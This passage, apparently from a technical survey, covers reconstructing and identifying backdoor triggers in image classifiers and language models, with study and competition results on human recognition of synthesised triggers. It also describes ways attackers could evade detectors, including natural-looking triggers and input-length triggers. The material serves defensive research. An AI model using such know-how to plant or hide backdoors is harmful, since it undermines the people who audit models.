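F is the probability that the model predicts the target class when the trigger is on an image, and I estimates how varied the triggers are. The first term of the loss falls to zero once F reaches the threshold β, after which only variety affects the loss. With α, the weight on variety, set to zero, the generator produced a few nearly identical triggers, while at 10 the triggers varied so much that their average attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply. Qiao and colleagues trained separate generators with β at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 because a lower threshold admits a wider range of triggers.

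MESA was tested on 51 black-and-white patterns, which cover all 512 possible patterns if rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same. After repair with triggers from the generator at β = 0.9, the original triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.4% on average and 5.9% in the worst run. Repair with the original triggers themselves left an average ASR of 2.4%. Repair with a single reconstructed trigger did about as well on the easier patterns, but left an ASR of more than 51% in its worst run.

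Qiao and colleagues helped the defender in these experiments by assuming it knew the trigger's approximate size, and their generator placed triggers by the same rule as the attacker. MESA is also better suited to repair than to identification, because it can produce thousands of working triggers but doesn't show which one the attacker used. The checkerboard results, for example, contain two opposite patterns, and a defender would have no reason to prefer either.

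### Asking people what they see

A three-by-three pattern doesn't depict anything, so these experiments can't show whether a person would recognise a more meaningful trigger. Casper and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper on feature synthesis. They planted 12 backdoors in one network that sorts photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet, using three types of trigger:

- **Patches.** A small picture of a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star or a strawberry, pasted at a random position. The ASR was between 92% and 98%.
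- **Styles.** The whole photograph, redrawn to look like jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain. The ASR was between 82% and 100%.
- **Natural features.** A fork, apple, sandwich or donut that was already in the photograph. The ASR was between 31% and 43%.

The natural features are not natural triggers in the sense used so far, because the researchers planted the association by changing labels. They also chose the target classes at random, so nobody could work out the trigger from the target class. For example, a strawberry changed the class from red wolf to goose.

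Of the 16 tools for highlighting the important parts of an image, only occlusion consistently located the patch triggers better than the edge detector did. Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn and records how the prediction changes.

Unlike those tools, the synthesis tools received no triggered images. Seven came from earlier work:

- TABOR adds further penalties on the size and shape of the trigger to the search used by Neural Cleanse.
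- Four versions of feature visualisation generate an image that strongly activates either the target class's output neuron or neurons deeper in the network. They describe the image either by its spatial frequencies (the Fourier versions) or with a small network that draws patterns (the CPPN versions).
- Adversarial patches come from a search over pixels that has to work on many images and at many positions.
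- Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) are patches made by adjusting the internal values of an image generator.

Casper and colleagues added two tools. RFLA-Gen retrains the image generator so it can produce many different patches. SNAFUE starts with ten synthetic patches and searches 265,457 real pictures for the 300 whose activations in the network are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any that the network associates with the target class. It then tests these on other images and keeps the ten that work best.

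To measure recognition, Casper and colleagues showed people ten pictures of each trigger from one tool and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. The wrong options had similar colours or meanings. Each tool had its own group of 100 people, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged by type of trigger. Random guessing would give 12.5%.

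| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
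| RFLA | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

TABOR is the closest of these tools to the trigger synthesis that backdoor defenders use. It did little better than guessing, and even that result may overstate its ability. Casper and colleagues say that its pictures essentially looked like random noise, and they suspect that the noise happened to resemble some of the style triggers more than it resembled the other options. This could explain why 45% of people chose jellybeans correctly. TABOR reproduced its original results on triggers of a few pixels, so its weakness is with larger and more complex ones.

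Many of the pictures probably pointed people towards the wrong answer, which is a more serious problem than being unreadable. In 26 of the 108 combinations of tool and trigger, at most 5% of people chose the right answer. Random guessing would have produced about one such result. Some of the low scores may have arisen because other options attracted more guesses. For the fork, 98% of people were right with RFLA and 1% with RFLA-Gen, although both tools draw patches with an image generator. A defender with only the RFLA-Gen pictures might have confidently named some other object.

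SNAFUE avoids noisy pictures by showing real ones, but it can still choose the wrong pictures. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to its collection in a separate test, SNAFUE included the actual trigger among its ten best pictures in only two cases.

The survey was easier than a defender's task because every question was about a real backdoor and the right answer was always on the list, so participants never had to decide whether the network was clean. But they couldn't test their guesses on the network, as a defender could.

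### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues then invited others to beat these results. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* offered $8,000 in prizes and set the target at 49%, the score for all nine tools together. Entrants submitted ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 triggers, and the organisers again surveyed 100 people. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the four leading methods, listed here in the order in which MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks them:

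1. **RFLA-Gen2**, which set a new record, improves on RFLA-Gen. It penalises patches that resemble the target class and looks for classes that the backdoored network confuses but a clean network doesn't.
2. **FEUD** reconstructs a patch by gradient descent, uses CLIP to describe it in words, and has a diffusion model (an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step) redraw it to match the description.
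3. **TextCAVs** returns words instead of pictures.
4. **Prototype Generation** generates varied images that activate the target class, with few assumptions about what they should look like.

The 12 triggers were public, so entrants could adjust their methods until the pictures looked right. A second challenge was a fairer test because the organisers revealed only the target classes of four further backdoors in the network, which had natural-feature triggers. Entrants could use any method to identify the triggers, and the table shows their guesses.

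| Entry | Spoon (target: lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

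This is the best evidence that specialists can read a reconstructed trigger. They had no list of options, and the backdoors were weak, with an ASR between 18% and 40%. However, the entrants knew that each target class had a backdoor and that the trigger was an ordinary object. The two entries that identified all four triggers also compared the suspect network with a clean one. Clean ImageNet classifiers are easy to download, but someone who buys a custom model usually has nothing to compare it with.

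*TextCAVs* (2024) shows most clearly why the comparison helps. The method takes a word such as "carrot", converts it into a vector with CLIP, and uses a trained linear layer to turn this into a direction, v, in the suspect network's activations. The network's sensitivity to the word is then

v · (gradient of the target class's score)

which estimates how much the score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. A clean network also responds to words related to the target class, so the automated version subtracts the clean network's sensitivity from the suspect's and ranks the words by the difference. The results are easy to read because they are already words, but the method can only return words on its list. For the competition, a language model wrote that list by suggesting words similar to ImageNet's class names.

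Casper and colleagues conclude that people can use current tools to find patch and natural-feature triggers but still struggle to find style triggers. Either the tools can't depict a style, or people can't recognise one.

### What makes a trigger readable

Searches over individual pixels tend to produce noise. In an earlier paper, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, say that perturbations of this kind are usually very difficult to interpret. Designers deal with this by adding a prior, which is an assumption about what a trigger looks like. In general, the search minimises

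loss(t, f(x′)) + λR

where R is large for triggers that don't fit the assumption. In Neural Cleanse, R is the size of the mask. A smoothness prior instead penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, and a topological prior favours a mask that forms one connected piece. An image generator imposes a stronger prior, because the search can only choose among pictures that the generator is able to draw.

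The survey compared two versions of feature visualisation that generated images to activate the same output neuron and differed only in how they described the image. With the Fourier description, 12% of people recognised the smiley emoji, compared with 97% with the CPPN description. For the fork, the figures were 10% and 83%.

If many patterns activate the backdoor almost equally well, the prior term R largely determines which one the search returns. Suppose a noisy patch has a loss of 0.02 and an R of 0.50, while a patch resembling a strawberry has a loss of 0.05 and an R of 0.10. With λ set to 1, their totals are 0.52 and 0.15, so the search returns the strawberry even though the noise activates the backdoor slightly better. The strawberry does activate the backdoor, but its appearance may reflect the generator's training images more than the attacker's trigger.

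FEUD increases this risk because a diffusion model redraws the trigger after the search. Casper and colleagues judged its pictures the most realistic in the competition, but if the caption given to the diffusion model is wrong, it will draw a convincing picture of the wrong object. A defender should test the redrawn picture on the suspect network before relying on it.

Prototype Generation uses weak priors to avoid features that look sensible but don't faithfully represent what the network has learned. The competition results suggest that this has a drawback, since the method came fourth with the survey participants, although its developers identified three of the four secret triggers themselves.

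*DISTIL* (2025) uses a diffusion model during the search. It starts with noise and gradually refines it into an image, using the suspect classifier's gradients to steer each step towards a trigger. It also adds random noise along the way, and it needs no clean images. *DISTIL* argues that existing methods search all possible pixels and "offer no assurances" that the result is more than an adversarial perturbation. Restricting the search to images that a diffusion model would generate should rule out many meaningless patterns, but it won't rule out natural triggers, which may look as realistic as planted ones.

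### Natural triggers and false alarms

Trigger synthesis will often find a natural trigger, because it searches for any pattern that changes the model's output. The problem is worst between similar classes. If the network separates two breeds of dog mainly by the colour of their ears, a small patch of the right colour may make it classify one breed as the other. A scanner that looks for unusually small triggers could then flag a clean model.

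Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to look for natural triggers in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Pasting in a picture of a cat could make the network classify an envelope as a carton, and a picture of a young child could make it classify a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. These errors probably come from biases in the training data, where cats sit in cartons and children ride tricycles. No similar explanation accounts for other results, in which black-and-white birds led to predictions of "killer whale" and red or orange cars to "fiddler crab".

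They also measured how common such pictures are. For each of the thousand classes, they tried to make the network misclassify its images as each of the five classes the network most often confused it with, keeping ten pictures for each pair. Of the resulting 50,000 pictures, 6.9% fooled the network on at least half of the images they were pasted onto, compared with 10.4% of pieces cut from real images of the target class.

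Natural triggers can also hide planted ones. Prototype Generation first searched for images that maximized the target class's score. Ordinary features of the class tended to obscure subtler ones, including the planted triggers, so it changed the search objective, but the ordinary features remained visible in many of the images. SNAFUE's wrong guess for the punching bag fits this pattern, since a clean network would be expected to associate boxing gloves with punching bags.

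#### Ex-Ray's test

*Ex-Ray* (2021), from the Purdue group that also developed ABS, tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones by examining the features they use. A trigger that turns cats into dogs is probably natural if it adds the features that normally distinguish dogs from cats, and probably planted if it uses other features.

The test has three steps:

1. Take images of the source class and the target class, and find a smallest set of neurons in one layer that separates them. Swapping the activations of these neurons between the two kinds of image should also swap the predictions.
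2. Do the same for source-class images with and without the reconstructed trigger.
3. Compare the two sets. If they are similar, treat the trigger as natural and discard the alarm.

The swap has to work in both directions because a one-way test could pick out neurons that are enough to produce the target class but that the network doesn't normally use to tell the two classes apart.

Suppose that neurons 3, 8 and 21 separate cats from dogs. A trigger that acts through neurons 3, 8 and 20 looks natural, while one that acts through neurons 40 and 57 looks planted. (These numbers are invented, and the real comparison also takes into account how strongly each neuron contributes.)

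The developers evaluated this on thousands of models, mostly from TrojAI's second to fourth rounds. It removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms raised by ABS and improved overall accuracy by 17% to 41%, but it also increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. It is a good choice if most of the models under inspection are clean, but a poor one if a single missed backdoor could do serious damage.

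An attacker could also design a trigger to evade the test by using the target class's ordinary features, since such a trigger would look natural. The penalty in CSO-LLM has the same weakness.

Another way to filter out natural triggers is to compare the suspect network with a clean one, as RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs do. The comparison doesn't depend on which features the trigger uses, but the clean network must have learned much the same shortcuts. If it was trained on different data, some natural triggers will appear in only one of the networks and look planted.

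### Does it matter whether anyone planted it?

Arguably, natural triggers are harmless and a scanner should ignore them. Every image classifier probably has some, so rejecting every model that contains one would leave none to deploy. Nobody designed them for an attack, and an attacker may not know they exist.

Reese and colleagues disagree, because an attacker could exploit a natural trigger just like a planted one. TrojAI's evaluators studied natural triggers in image networks and language models, and probed the image networks with patch attacks. An attacker can use the same search methods as a defender, and needs only a copy of the model to run them.

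The danger of a natural trigger depends on which classes it connects. Casper and colleagues tested whether pasted pictures could make a network misclassify clothing as something found in traffic, such as a fire engine or a street sign. They chose clothing because it usually appears with people, so the test bears on whether a car might fail to detect a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 natural pictures fooled the network on at least half of the images, although 54% fooled it on at least one image. The synthetic patches usually fooled it on more than half.

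Natural objects are therefore unreliable triggers between unrelated classes, and a planted patch with an ASR above 90% is a much greater threat. But an attacker could print a synthetic patch instead of using a natural object. A defender deciding whether to deploy a model should judge any trigger by how reliably it works, how easily someone could use it and how much harm the resulting mistake would do. Confusing two dog breeds may not matter in a photo library, even if someone planted the trigger. Whether it was planted matters when the defender wants to accuse a supplier or know whether other backdoors are likely.

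### Triggers that have no picture

Some triggers would be hard to recognise even if the search worked perfectly, because they are not objects. Examples include styles and the facial characteristics in *FaceHack* (2020), where the trigger is a change in the face itself, made by a social-media filter or by the person moving their facial muscles. The change spreads across the image and adapts to each face, so Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern can't express it. They can't express WaNet's warp for much the same reason.

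A more flexible search might produce altered faces that activate such a backdoor. The defender would then have to identify what those faces had in common. If the trigger were a smile, this might be obvious, but the faces might also share a lighting effect or skin texture introduced by the search. To find out which feature mattered, the defender could photograph the same people with and without a smile under the same lighting. Accidental activation would be hard to avoid, since people often smile at cameras.

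In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input to a language model, so a defender has no phrase to recover. A search over tokens could return any text that was long enough. Someone who read that text for clues would be misled, and a filter that blocked it would not stop other inputs of the same length. Most of the searches described earlier look for triggers of only a few tokens and would probably never reach the required length.

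BAIT might still recover the attacker's target text if the wording is fixed, because it doesn't search for the trigger. To find the trigger, a defender would have to send the model harmless prompts of many lengths and check whether its behaviour changes at a particular length. The result would be a number of tokens, which is easy to understand but few people would think to look for.
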